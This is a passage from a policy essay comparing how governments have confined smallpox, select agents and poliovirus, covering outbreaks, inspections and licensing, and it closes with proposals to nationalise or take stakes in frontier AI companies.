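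### The Birmingham outbreak

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill on 11 August 1978 and died a month later. She is the last person known to have died of smallpox. Her darkroom was one floor above a laboratory where the virologist Henry Bedson studied variola virus. Bedson took his own life that September. Parker's mother caught a mild case and recovered. Health officials stopped the outbreak by vaccinating and isolating several hundred contacts.

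The British government appointed an inquiry led by the microbiologist Reginald Shooter. It concluded that Parker had caught a strain that Bedson's laboratory had handled in late July, and that the virus had most probably travelled up a service duct to a room where she often used the telephone. It could not rule out that she had been infected through direct contact with a person or object from the laboratory. She had last been vaccinated in 1966.

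The inquiry also found that outside checks had failed. WHO's inspectors had told Bedson that his facilities fell short of their standards, but recommended only a few changes in procedure. A British advisory group had twice let the work continue. WHO wanted as few laboratories as possible to keep the virus and had refused to make Birmingham an approved centre, so Bedson was due to stop at the end of 1978. He told WHO that his work with the virus was declining, but he was actually doing more of it to finish in time. A deadline for giving up a dangerous material can therefore increase the danger as the deadline approaches.

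Britain's safety regulator prosecuted the university, but magistrates acquitted it in 1979 after expert witnesses doubted that enough virus could have drifted through the duct to infect anyone. The microbiologist Mark Pallen raised similar doubts in *The Last Days of Smallpox* (2018). Breman still gives the duct as the route, without qualification. The match between the strains leaves little doubt that the virus came from the laboratory, so the dispute is about how it reached Parker.

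Fewer than twenty laboratories still held the virus when Parker fell ill in Birmingham, so WHO's requests had already brought about most of the consolidation, though the outbreak is often said to have caused it. The outbreak did make it much harder for the remaining holders to argue that they were safe. Britain moved its stocks to a government laboratory at Porton Down and then, in 1982, to Atlanta. South Africa destroyed its own in December 1983.

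### Why confinement cost so little

Few people lost anything when their laboratory gave up variola virus, and WHO had no profitable industry to buy out. Hospitals had no smallpox patients left to diagnose. Manufacturers could keep making smallpox vaccine without variola, because the vaccine contains vaccinia, a related but much milder virus.

Scientists gave up some research, but most of those WHO consulted thought the loss was small. Before a meeting in March 1986, a member of WHO's expert committee surveyed about 60 virologists in 21 countries on whether anyone should keep the virus indefinitely, and only five said yes. The committee concluded that fragments of the virus's DNA, which cannot cause smallpox, would be enough for future diagnosis.

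Companies could also use the virus without holding it. The American firm SIGA developed tecovirimat, a smallpox drug, and government scientists tested it against live variola virus at the CDC. SIGA got its data without adding another place from which the virus could escape. This arrangement suits a material that developers need only occasionally, but it would burden a company far more if it had to use the material every day.

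WHO's policy focused mainly on the number and quality of laboratories, and less on whether they were publicly or privately owned. Most of the laboratories that gave up the virus were public institutes or universities. Smallpox is therefore a better precedent for keeping a hazard in very few places than for taking it away from businesses. Other dangerous pathogens, which still occur in nature and have more uses, stayed with many holders, some of them private.

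### Two repositories and their inspectors

Russia's stock is now at VECTOR, a state research centre at Koltsovo in Siberia. Both repositories need WHO's approval for each study that uses live virus. They send a proposal to WHO's advisory committee on variola research, which refuses it or approves it for a stated purpose and period. The scientists then report their results at the committee's annual meeting. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee also oversees the distribution of variola DNA to other laboratories. No outside laboratory may hold more than a fifth of the virus's genome.

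National governments can compel compliance by law, which WHO cannot do. Since 2004, United States federal law has made it a crime, punishable by at least 25 years in prison, to make or possess variola virus without the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services. This amounts to a state monopoly within one country, although Congress passed the law two decades after the other laboratories had given up their stocks.

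In 2007 the World Health Assembly told WHO to inspect both repositories every two years and to publish the reports, after removing anything that would compromise security. WHO has often missed that interval, according to the dates in its *Variola virus repository safety inspections*. Inspectors visited VECTOR in early 2019 and next returned in October 2023, more than four and a half years later. Three years passed between their visits to the CDC in 2019 and 2022. The COVID-19 pandemic probably explains much of this, but not the gaps of about three years between the CDC inspections of 2009, 2012 and 2015. Publication can also be slow. The report on the May 2022 inspection has a reference number from 2024 (WHO, 2024).

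The inspectors usually visit when a laboratory is shut down and decontaminated for annual maintenance. They can then enter areas that are hard to reach when staff are handling live virus, but they do not see that work. American nuclear reactors, by comparison, have resident inspectors who watch the plant in operation.

WHO last inspected VECTOR from 3 to 8 November 2025. In 2016, an earlier team found that VECTOR met biosafety and biosecurity standards but asked for further work on some issues (The Moscow Times, 2019). WHO last inspected the CDC from 27 April to 1 May 2026. It reported sustained compliance with international standards and nothing that needed immediate correction, but identified areas to strengthen and asked the CDC for an action plan.

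That inspection had been in some doubt because President Trump had ordered the United States to leave WHO. Talk With Rattan's *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025) gave May 2026 as the date of the next visit. The withdrawal took formal effect on 22 January 2026, when it was unclear how joint work would continue, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The CDC still let the inspectors in a little over three months later. This is encouraging, but it also shows how much the system depends on consent. A government that refused an inspection would face criticism and perhaps a matching refusal from the other custodian, but WHO could not force its way in.

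WHO cannot close a repository that performs poorly. In its 2017 report on the CDC, WHO asked for an improvement plan within 30 days and stated that responsibility for safe storage remained with the CDC. One of the CDC's freezers for smallpox virus was broken for four months in 2021, according to the title of a forum post that draws on an advisory committee report, *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus (smallpox) collection*. VECTOR has also had accidents that did not involve smallpox. A researcher there died in 2004 after pricking herself with a needle that carried Ebola virus. In September 2019 a gas cylinder exploded in a room under repair, injuring one person. VECTOR said that the room contained no biohazardous material, according to Fierce Biotech's *Blast rocks Russian lab that stores smallpox virus*.

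Neither repository is known to have caused a case of smallpox in more than forty years. This is only modest evidence that they are safe, since even two fairly careless laboratories might go that long without an infection.

### The Soviet weapons programme

The Soviet Union proposed the worldwide eradication of smallpox in the late 1950s and donated much of the vaccine, while its armed forces prepared to use the virus as a weapon. Most of the detail about the weapons work comes from Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons organisation, who moved to the United States in 1992. In *Biohazard* (1999) he wrote that a military plant near Moscow kept some 20 tonnes of variola virus for weapons, and that VECTOR worked on mass-producing it during the 1980s. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such work, in 1972.

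Nobody outside Russia has been able to verify Alibek's quantities, and he stood to profit from his account. But President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet Union had continued an illegal biological weapons programme. There is also evidence of an accident in 1971, when ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and three of them died. The Soviet government did not tell WHO. Three decades later a retired Soviet general, Pyotr Burgasov, said a weapons test on an island in that sea had caused the outbreak. Some specialists still think a natural infection is possible.

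Russia also chose the virus's new location itself, moving the official stock from Moscow to VECTOR on 27 September 1994 under a joint order of several ministries. Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, who work at VECTOR, attribute the move to the hazard of handling live virus in the capital. WHO inspected the new laboratory in 1995 and formally recognised it as a repository in 1997. The move may well have improved safety, since VECTOR had better containment. But WHO approved the new custodian only after the move, and according to Alibek, that custodian had been part of the weapons programme.

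This was the gravest failure of state custody, and better security would not have prevented it. A government can want the virus because it is dangerous, and smallpox became a more effective weapon as countries stopped vaccinating. WHO's inspections check for accidents and theft, and they would probably not reveal a second stock at a military site. Taking the virus away from universities and companies does not address this problem, but it may still have been right, because each additional holder increased the risk of another accident like the one in Birmingham.

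### Vials in a government storeroom

On 1 July 2014, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) employees found six vials from the 1950s labelled as variola while clearing a laboratory storage room on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus in Bethesda, Maryland. The NIH had transferred the laboratory to the FDA in 1972, according to Maine Public's *Smallpox Virus Found In Unsecured NIH Lab* (2014), and evidently nobody had checked everything that came with it. The vials were intact, and there was no sign that anyone had been exposed.

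Police helped take the vials to the CDC in Atlanta on 7 July, and overnight tests there confirmed that they contained variola DNA. Later tests found live virus in two of them. The CDC destroyed all six in February 2015 while WHO staff watched. According to Grens's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems*, a later review judged the response appropriate but found security weaknesses. The National Institutes of Health searched all its laboratories, and the FDA changed how it keeps inventories.

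For some thirty years, then, the United States unknowingly had a third site with live smallpox virus. The staff who looked after that storeroom had inherited the box and did not deliberately break any rule. Private laboratories can lose track of vials just as easily. In 2021 a worker at a Merck vaccine laboratory in Pennsylvania found vials labelled "smallpox", which turned out to contain vaccinia. State ownership did not protect against this kind of failure, though a thorough search in the 1970s might have. No count of the world's stocks can be certain, because vials are small and last a long time in the cold.

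### Whether to destroy the last stocks

WHO's expert committee decided in 1986 that there was no need to keep live virus, and in 1990 it called for the destruction of all stocks by December 1993. Scientists disagreed about this at a congress in Glasgow in August 1993, and the deadline passed. In 1996 the World Health Assembly endorsed destruction but postponed it to 30 June 1999. Moss and Smith describe this decision as an endorsement, Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov as a postponement. In 1999 the Assembly put destruction off again, until 2002 at the latest, so that scientists could develop better tests, drugs and vaccines. It then let that date pass too. In 2024 it endorsed continued retention, with a review planned for 2029 or sooner, but it has never revoked the recommendation to destroy the virus.

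The best case for destruction is that scientists have largely met the goals of 1999, so each further year of research adds less protection while still carrying some risk of an accident in a largely unvaccinated world. Lane (2011), in *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major*, already thought they had met those goals before American regulators had approved any drug for smallpox. Regulators have since approved two, along with a safer vaccine. Lane, a retired epidemiologist, added that other states could cite the American and Russian stocks to justify weapons of their own, and that once the known stocks were gone, everyone would know that any new case was deliberate. The Bethesda vials, found in 2014, weaken that last point, because a forgotten sample could also infect someone.

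Those who want to keep the virus reply that existing defences are inadequate and that only live variola can show whether new ones work, because related viruses in monkeys or mice reproduce the human disease imperfectly. The National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024), written to inform the American government's position at that year's Assembly, concluded that some live-virus research remained essential for the foreseeable future. It called for safer single-dose vaccines and for drugs that attack the virus in different ways, in case it became resistant. The argument has some merit. Tecovirimat protects animals, but in two trials reported in 2024 it did not speed recovery from mpox, a related disease, so it is uncertain how well it would work against smallpox in people.

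One weakness of this reply is that it could justify keeping the virus indefinitely, since better drugs are always possible. WHO's committee now also cites benefits for mpox as a reason to keep it. Some of the scientists who advise on how much research remains would do that research themselves, and the two governments that hold the virus have repeatedly asked for more time.

Both sides also appeal to the possibility of making the virus artificially. Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov argue that this makes destruction pointless, because the threat would remain. But it also means that less would be lost by destroying the stocks, because WHO could authorise scientists to recreate live virus if they ever needed it. Destruction would no longer be the irrevocable step the committee feared in 1986. Artificial synthesis therefore does not settle the dispute, and the decision depends mainly on whether the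 next few years of experiments are worth the risk of an escape. The case for setting a firm date for destruction looks stronger now than it did in 1999, when doctors had no approved smallpox drug.

### The horsepox synthesis

In January 2018 a small team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta reported making infectious horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is a relative of variola that is not known to cause serious disease in people. Tonix, an American drug company, paid for the work, hoping to turn the virus into a safer smallpox vaccine. WHO's committee had no power to approve or refuse the project because its rules cover only variola.

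Critics objected that existing vaccines met the need, and that publication would make it easier for someone to recreate smallpox. Evans replied that scientists had long assumed such a synthesis was possible, and that governments would not prepare until somebody proved it. The journal's committee on dangerous research decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. Evans had a point about governments, but telling officials privately would have warned them just as well, and he had already described the result to WHO's committee in 2016, more than a year before he published it.

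Since the synthesis, securing the two official stocks no longer prevents a capable and determined group from obtaining the virus by another route. It still prevents theft and accidental release, which remain good reasons to have few repositories. But scientists have put the genome sequences of about 50 variola samples in public databases to help develop diagnostic tests, and no government can recall them. Copied model weights can't be recalled either, although turning a sequence into a virus still takes specialised skill and equipment. The National Academies therefore concluded that even the certain destruction of every existing collection would not rule out the return of smallpox.

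DNA synthesis also has defensive uses. At its November 2021 meeting, WHO's committee noted that scientists in one country had reconstructed the virus that causes COVID-19 from its sequence before the country had reported a case, which helped them start on tests and vaccines sooner. A general ban on synthesis would sacrifice such benefits, whereas the ban on keeping variola had almost no downside. Governments that want to stop someone from recreating the smallpox virus now have to consider the companies that make DNA to order, which have never needed a sample of the virus and are mostly private.

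## 1996 to 2026: dangerous pathogens held by private bodies under licence

Most dangerous pathogens never came under a state monopoly. In the mid-1990s almost anyone in the United States could legally own plague bacteria. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio and a member of a white supremacist group, ordered three vials by post. The American Type Culture Collection, a private non-profit supplier, shipped them to a laboratory he had made up, and became suspicious only when he telephoned to ask why they were late. Owning the bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud.

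Congress responded in 1996 by telling the Department of Health and Human Services to list the pathogens and toxins most dangerous to the public, now called select agents, and to regulate their shipment. From April 1997 a laboratory had to register before it sent or received a select agent. Laboratories that only stored agents did not have to register, so nobody had a complete list of those holding anthrax bacteria in autumn 2001, when someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators. In June 2002 Congress required laboratories to register to possess the agents too. Companies, universities and hospitals could still own them, but now needed a permit, as the owners of reactors do.

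### What a licence requires

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, with the CDC covering threats to people and the Department covering threats to animals and plants. An applicant lists the agents it wants, the people who will handle them, the rooms and the planned work. Inspectors check the site before the programme issues a certificate, which holders usually have to renew every three years. The certificate covers only what the applicant listed. The programme approved 960 changes to certificates in 2024, more than half of them to alter the description of a project (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025). Each shipment also needs its own approval.

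The FBI checks everyone who will have access to the pathogens against criminal, immigration and other records, and repeats the check every three years. The law bars people who have been convicted of a serious crime, are in the country unlawfully or use illegal drugs, among others. The checks cannot detect a grudge that does not appear in the records. In 2024 the checks excluded 18 people, and 8,902 had approval at the end of the year.

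Since 2013, stricter rules have applied to Tier 1 agents, those that could do the most harm if deliberately misused. They include anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and botulinum toxin. Holders must assess each person's suitability before granting access, watch for worrying changes afterwards, and put at least three physical barriers between an intruder and the agent. Just over half of all registered holders have permission for a Tier 1 agent.

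Holders must report any theft, loss or release immediately. A release includes a needle-stick injury or a spill outside a safety cabinet, so most releases are confined to the laboratory. The programme can inspect without warning, and it carried out 196 inspections in 2024. It can suspend or revoke a registration, but did neither that year.

Much of this oversight depends on licence holders being honest. In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from a select agent. The university told the CDC only in 2007, after a watchdog group had asked for its records. The CDC halted the university's select agent work, and the university later paid $1 million.

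Penalties also fall unevenly on public and private holders. Wikipedia's *Select Agent Program* cites testimony from an official named Demske that the health department's inspector general had found violations in 30 of the 68 cases referred by the CDC. The office had sent notices of violation to five federal bodies, three universities and two other private organisations. Nobody had fined a federal agency, and such a fine would only have moved money between parts of the government.

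Forgotten samples are another weak point, as the smallpox vials in Bethesda showed. In January 2024 officials proposed requiring anyone who discovers a select agent to report it (Federal Register, 2024). The Agriculture Department's final rule that December left out this requirement and only removed five pathogens from the list, according to the Federal Register.

### Who holds the agents

The programme's figures for the end of 2024 were still the newest that CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* listed in July 2026.

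| Type of holder | Registered holders | Access approvals | Holders with a maximum-containment laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, public and private | 82 | 3,517 | 2 |
| State and local government | 66 | 972 | 0 |
| Companies | 39 | 1,221 | 0 |
| Federal government | 31 | 2,763 | 5 |
| Private non-profit bodies | 12 | 752 | 1 |
| Total | 230 | 9,225 | 8 |

The approvals add up to more than 8,902 because some people work at several places. The programme counts public and private universities together, so the exact private share is unknown, but companies and private non-profit bodies alone make up 22 per cent of holders. No company has a maximum-containment laboratory, the kind scientists need to work with Ebola virus. Congress never reserved such work for the state, so the more likely reasons are the cost of these laboratories and the small market for what they produce.

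The total has probably fallen since, because the December 2024 rule removed three species of *Brucella* from the list in January 2025, and these were the agents laboratories most often registered with the CDC. It had already fallen from 291 in 2015.

In 2024 the programme received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of theft. Record-keeping errors explained eight of the losses, and the holder recovered the material in the ninth. Only 83 of the release reports came from registered holders. The other 190 came from unregistered laboratories, such as those in hospitals, where staff may handle a patient's sample before they know what is in it. Nobody fell ill from the releases, but 945 people received medical checks or treatment, 876 of them from unregistered laboratories.

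These numbers cannot show whether private holders are safer than public ones, because the programme does not divide releases by type of holder. Even if it did, a fair comparison would need to account for how much work each group did and how dangerous it was. The 31 federal bodies have more than twice as many approved workers as the 39 companies, and most of the maximum-containment laboratories. A laboratory that reports every minor spill will also look worse than one that hides its spills.

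The programme reports that select agent work in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory worker since 2003, and has caused no known illness among the public. This record is reassuring, but it does not cover strains that the rules exempt. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died after catching an exempt, weakened strain of plague bacteria in his laboratory, so his death is not counted.

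### Why companies may keep poliovirus

Poliovirus is the closest comparison with smallpox. Two of its three wild types are extinct in nature. Scientists last detected type 2 in 1999 and type 3 in 2012. Type 1 still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The extinction is less complete than smallpox's because the weakened virus in oral vaccine can spread among unvaccinated people and regain the ability to cause paralysis.

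But manufacturers need poliovirus to make inactivated polio vaccine, whereas smallpox vaccine contains a virus other than smallpox. They grow live poliovirus in bulk and then kill it. According to WHO (2015), Bilthoven Biologicals, a private Dutch company, starts from wild strains of all three types. It therefore produces large amounts of type 2, which nobody has found in the wild for more than a quarter of a century.

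In 2018 the World Health Assembly asked countries to list their poliovirus stocks, destroy what they did not need, and keep the rest only in certified facilities. WHO's containment plan (WHO, 2022) allows facilities to keep the virus for vaccine production, diagnosis and research, but calls for as few of them as possible. The plan also covers the area around each facility, because a leak does less harm where most people are vaccinated and sewage is treated.

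Under the scheme, a country's health ministry designates a facility and a national authority audits it. If the authority is satisfied, it sends its report to a global commission, which decides whether to grant an international certificate. A facility starts with a certificate of participation, may then receive an interim certificate, and gets a full one when it meets every requirement. The first full certificate went to a vaccine plant in March 2025, according to *Poliovirus-essential facility in Belgium awarded world's first Certificate of Containment* (2025), from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes WHO.

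The scheme has been better at reducing the number of facilities that hold poliovirus than at certifying them. GPEI's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission* (2026) records a fall from 102 facilities in 30 countries in 2018 to 71 in 21 countries in October 2025. By 3 August 2026 there were 70 in 20 countries, according to GPEI's *Country progress towards poliovirus containment certification* (2026), and ten of the facilities had full certificates, up from three the previous November. Part of that increase came in a single quarter, for which GPEI's *Australia, Belgium, Hungary, Canada, France and Indonesia achieve poliovirus containment certification* reports new certificates in six countries.

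The deadline for all of them is the end of 2026. GPEI's *Key GCC recommendations concerning poliovirus containment* (2025) allows facilities with type 1 or type 3 to meet it with an interim certificate and an agreed date for the full one. At most 22 of the 70 had either certificate in August, and some of the interim ones had expired, so most would fail even this easier test. The United States has 22 facilities, more than any other country, and none is fully certified. In November 2025 the global commission expressed "deep concern" that it lacked information about the US facilities. It was also concerned that none of China's seven facilities had even a certificate of participation, and that Romania had no national authority to inspect its one facility.

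Neither WHO nor the commission can force a country to comply, and closing a plant would reduce the supply of vaccine. Inactivated vaccine was scarce between 2014 and 2018. Jamal Ahmed, who directs WHO's polio programme, warned at a meeting with manufacturers that a single failure, in containment or elsewhere, could disrupt the whole system (GPEI, 2025). A regulator that depends on a plant's output will hesitate to close it, whoever owns the plant.

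Somebody must keep poliovirus to meet medical need, but it does not have to be a company. The Dutch state made polio vaccine at Bilthoven until 2012, when it sold the plant to the group that owns the Serum Institute of India. Governments could have kept or bought such plants and hired contractors to run them, as the United States did with plutonium. They certified private plants instead, probably because the plants already existed and worked. The medical need may not last. Researchers are developing vaccines from virus-like particles, which resemble the virus's shell but contain no live virus. If these replace the present vaccines, governments could confine poliovirus much as they confined smallpox.

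### Four failures and who noticed them

The anthrax letters of September and October 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the Army's research institute in Fort Detrick, Maryland, prepared and posted them alone. He took his own life in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The FBI's genetic evidence linked the spores to a flask in his care. In 2011, a National Academies committee found this evidence consistent with the FBI's conclusion but weaker than the Justice Department had claimed, because the same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture. The science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not judge the rest of the case, such as Ivins's unexplained late nights in the laboratory.

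A hospital doctor in Florida detected the attack when he recognised anthrax in a patient. Nobody at Fort Detrick had reported anything missing, and an inventory might not have revealed the theft of a few spores. If the FBI is right, the attacker was authorised to use a state laboratory and had no criminal conviction to disqualify him, so neither state custody nor a records check would have stopped him. The suitability assessments for Tier 1 address this threat more directly, though they rely on colleagues and doctors to report concerns.

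In May 2015 a private company in Maryland told the CDC that it had grown live anthrax bacteria from a supposedly dead sample. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that irradiated spores to kill them and sent them to laboratories developing tests for the disease. Investigators found that the Army had no reliable standard for how much radiation to use or how to check that it had worked. Dugway had tested small samples before damaged spores had time to recover. Over about a decade, material from suspect batches had reached nearly 200 laboratories in all fifty states and several other countries. Nobody fell ill, but more than twenty people took antibiotics as a precaution.

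In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out in Britain near a site at Pirbright in Surrey shared by a publicly funded institute and Merial, a private vaccine company. Both worked there with the strain that infected the cattle. Live virus had most probably leaked from an old drain into soil, which lorries then carried off the site and past a farm. Much of the virus probably came from Merial, which grew it in far larger volumes, but the institute owned the drain. Both had known that the drain needed work but disagreed over who should pay. The disease reached eight farms and cost the government about £47 million, with further losses for farmers. The agriculture ministry had licensed the site while also being a major customer of the institute, a conflict of interest much like that of the Atomic Energy Commission. The government later moved inspection to the independent safety regulator.

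The release in Belgium came from an entirely private company, the drug maker GSK. On 2 September 2014 a worker at its Rixensart vaccine plant mistakenly released live type 3 poliovirus into the sewers, and it passed through a treatment works into a river. The virologist Philip Minor puts the amount at 45 litres, containing about ten trillion infectious particles. GSK discovered the error itself and told the authorities within days. The authorities judged the danger very low because the river had diluted the virus and about 95 per cent of Belgians had been vaccinated. No cases of polio followed. Minor also describes a 2017 accident at a Dutch vaccine plant that exposed two workers to wild type 2 poliovirus. One became infected and shed virus for 29 days.

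Two of these four failures began in government laboratories, one at a shared site and one at a company. Four cases are too few to show which kind of holder is safer, and the government laboratories were doing work that few companies do. Only GSK noticed its own accident; a doctor, a customer and a farmer discovered the others. A duty to report helps only when the holder knows that something has gone wrong, so regulators also need ways to detect failures independently, such as testing sewage near vaccine plants.

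### High-risk experiments and DNA orders

Laboratories licensed to hold a pathogen still need prior approval under the select agent rules for a few kinds of experiment, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. The rules apply no matter who funds the work. In 2024 the programme approved both of the requests it received for such experiments, which involved botulinum toxin.

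Most other federal oversight of dangerous experiments works through grants. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy on research that might make a pathogen more contagious or more deadly. It required universities and other recipients of federal money to identify such projects and submit them for review. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Kuiken, 2024), an overview for Congress, listed waiting to see how agencies applied the policy as one option for legislators. But on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. He also paused federal funding for the most dangerous of these experiments until a new policy was ready.

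The same order gave officials 90 days to revise the rules on synthetic DNA. Many companies that make DNA to order voluntarily compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. A 2024 federal framework would have required scientists with federal grants to buy only from companies that do this screening. At first, companies would have checked stretches of at least 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA), and from October 2026 stretches of at least 50, because a buyer can join short pieces together.

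Neither replacement had appeared by the end of 2025, and it is unclear whether either is in force in late 2026. Even a strict new framework would leave a gap if it relied on grants, because a privately funded buyer could buy from a company that does not screen. Trump acknowledged this gap in his order, which called for a strategy on privately funded research and a proposal for legislation if the government lacked the necessary powers.

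A test also showed that voluntary screening was easy to evade. With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the DNA. The fragments were harmless separately and legal to sell, and making a virus from them would still have taken skill.

### Why a monopoly would have fitted badly

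Laboratories can acquire select agents unintentionally, by finding them in samples. In 2024 they sent the programme 1,484 reports of such findings, mostly in samples from patients and animals. These included 214 findings of the bacterium that causes tularaemia, an infection carried by rabbits and ticks, and 12 of the one that causes plague. A strict ban on private possession would put a private hospital in breach of the law whenever it grew one of these bacteria from a patient's blood. Under the existing rules, an unregistered laboratory must report the agent and then register, destroy it or transfer it to someone with a permit.

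Congress could have avoided this problem by claiming ownership of every culture while letting hospitals keep them, much as it did with small amounts of fissionable material in 1946. But government ownership would have added little to safety, as with reactor fuel. Neither a state monopoly nor licensing could keep these pathogens from a determined attacker, who could still look for them in soil, ticks or sick animals. But licensing can keep ready-made, well-studied strains from people like Harris, and it burdens everyone else much less than a monopoly would.

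That burden would have been heavy under a state monopoly because so many organisations use the agents. State laboratories need them to confirm diagnoses, universities study them, and companies use them to develop vaccines and tests. Botulinum toxin is a Tier 1 agent, but it is also the active ingredient of Botox, which doctors use to treat muscle spasms and migraine as well as wrinkles. The state could in principle have run all of this work itself, but it would have had to take over a large and varied field of medicine and research, and the danger would still have existed in nature.

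Controls on rinderpest, a cattle disease, tightened when these conditions disappeared. After international bodies declared it eradicated in 2011, they asked countries to destroy their stocks of the virus or move them to a few approved laboratories. Few companies had any reason to object. Pirbright destroyed its stocks in 2019 after recording their genetic sequences.

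## 2023 to 2026: proposals to put frontier AI under state control

Some people who want the American government to control frontier AI want it to own the companies or run its own project, while others want it to hold shares. The most far-reaching bill in Congress would leave the companies privately owned but require them to ask permission. The Trump administration has pressured AI firms without owning them.

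### Ownership because of the danger

Charles Jennings, who had run an AI company, argued in a 2023 Politico Magazine essay, *There's Only One Way to Control AI: Nationalization*, that AI was too dangerous to leave to competing firms. He proposed a federal commission modelled on the Atomic Energy Commission. The state would take over the most advanced AI systems, much as the first Commission took over the plutonium works. But the model was flawed, because the Atomic Energy Commission promoted the nuclear industry while judging its safety. A commission for AI would need an independent regulator from the start, with power over both the commission and companies.

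In *Situational Awareness* (2024), more a forecast than a proposal, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would be running some kind of project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought officials would act once they saw its military value and realised how easily China could steal model weights from poorly guarded companies. His precedent was the Manhattan Project, but he did not expect Congress to seize the companies. They might join by agreement, as defence contractors do, and a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site. The state would hold the weights and decide how they were used, while the companies might keep their shareholders and much of the daily work.

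The dates Aschenbrenner gave for a state takeover have not passed, but so far the administration has preferred voluntary agreements to a joint project. Even if he is right, his prediction does not show that the state should take over.

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, bases his case for state control on the claim that AI is a weapon of mass destruction. If he is right, nuclear weapons are the strongest precedent, because Congress has never let a private firm own one. But Congress has let firms own nuclear reactors since 1954, even though reactors make plutonium. Frontier models are also commercial products, so calling them weapons does not settle whether Congress should treat them like bombs or like reactors.

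Congress has considered state ownership only as something to study. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The Energy Department, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons laboratories, would have 90 days to set up a programme for testing AI systems, partly in secret (AGORA, 2025). Under the bill's text, the programme would also draw up options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The Secretary of Energy would send Congress a permanent plan within 360 days.

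A takeover would almost certainly need a law of this kind, because a President acting alone has little power to seize companies. In 1952 Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress.

### Ownership for the sake of democracy

Another argument for public ownership would hold even if AI were harmless. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the two companies may never make enough money to satisfy investors. Models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, and Chinese and open-source competitors give away models that are only a few months behind. Schneier and Sanders propose that the government turn the companies into public agencies if they collapse.

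Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, propose splitting each AI company in two. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. The data centres would become a utility with local or regional owners and regulated charges. The public would get models that carry no advertising, are trained only on properly licensed data and are accountable to voters.

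This case conflicts with the argument from danger. Schneier and Sanders think the companies' goal of replacing people with artificial general intelligence is fanciful, and they would wait for the stock market to reject the companies before acting. Waiting would be reckless if Ackerman is right, since the state would leave a weapon of mass destruction in private hands for as long as it was profitable. But if the companies' goal is fanciful, Ackerman loses much of the reason for a takeover. Someone could consistently want public ownership for both reasons, but would have to decide whether the state should act when AI reaches a certain capability or when the companies go bankrupt.

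Schneier and Sanders cite as precedents the public institutions behind American spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power. The nuclear laboratories fit their plan less well than they suggest, because contractors ran the laboratories and hired the staff. Schneier and Sanders want government agencies with salaries close to civil service levels, and they accept that dissatisfied researchers will leave. By their own account, a model is out of date within months, so an agency that lost its best researchers might soon own little of value. Having contractors run the agencies would reduce this problem but would also restore some of the high pay they object to.

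The proposals also cite public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, which build their own models. Private companies continue to operate alongside these laboratories, so the examples support adding a public supplier more than taking over the existing private ones.

### Shares without custody

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to hold 50 per cent of the leading AI companies. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a bill for a public investment fund, reached the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The closest precedent is Alaska's fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. The known discussions between the companies and the administration have involved much smaller stakes, such as the five per cent that Sam Altman floated.

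A shareholder can vote for directors and on some major decisions, and receives a share of any dividends. Those rights do not entitle the federal government to inspect a data centre, take custody of model weights or order the company to switch off a model. With exactly half of the votes, the government could block most proposals, and with a few allies it could choose the board, which could then insist on more caution. But this would affect only the companies in the fund. A competitor outside it, or a developer who released an open-weight model, would face no new rule.

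The government's influence also depends on the terms of its shares. In June 2025 the Trump administration obtained a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the President veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. In August it agreed to take about ten per cent of the chipmaker Intel, with no seat on the board and a promise to vote with the directors on most matters. A single share with a veto over model releases would give the state more authority over AI safety than a ten per cent stake on Intel's terms.

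A large stake could even make a government less willing to act on safety. If a public fund owned half of a $1 trillion company, a safety order that cut the company's value by ten per cent would cost the fund $50 billion. Officials would then be regulating an industry whose profits they had promised to voters, a conflict much like the Atomic Energy Commission's.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

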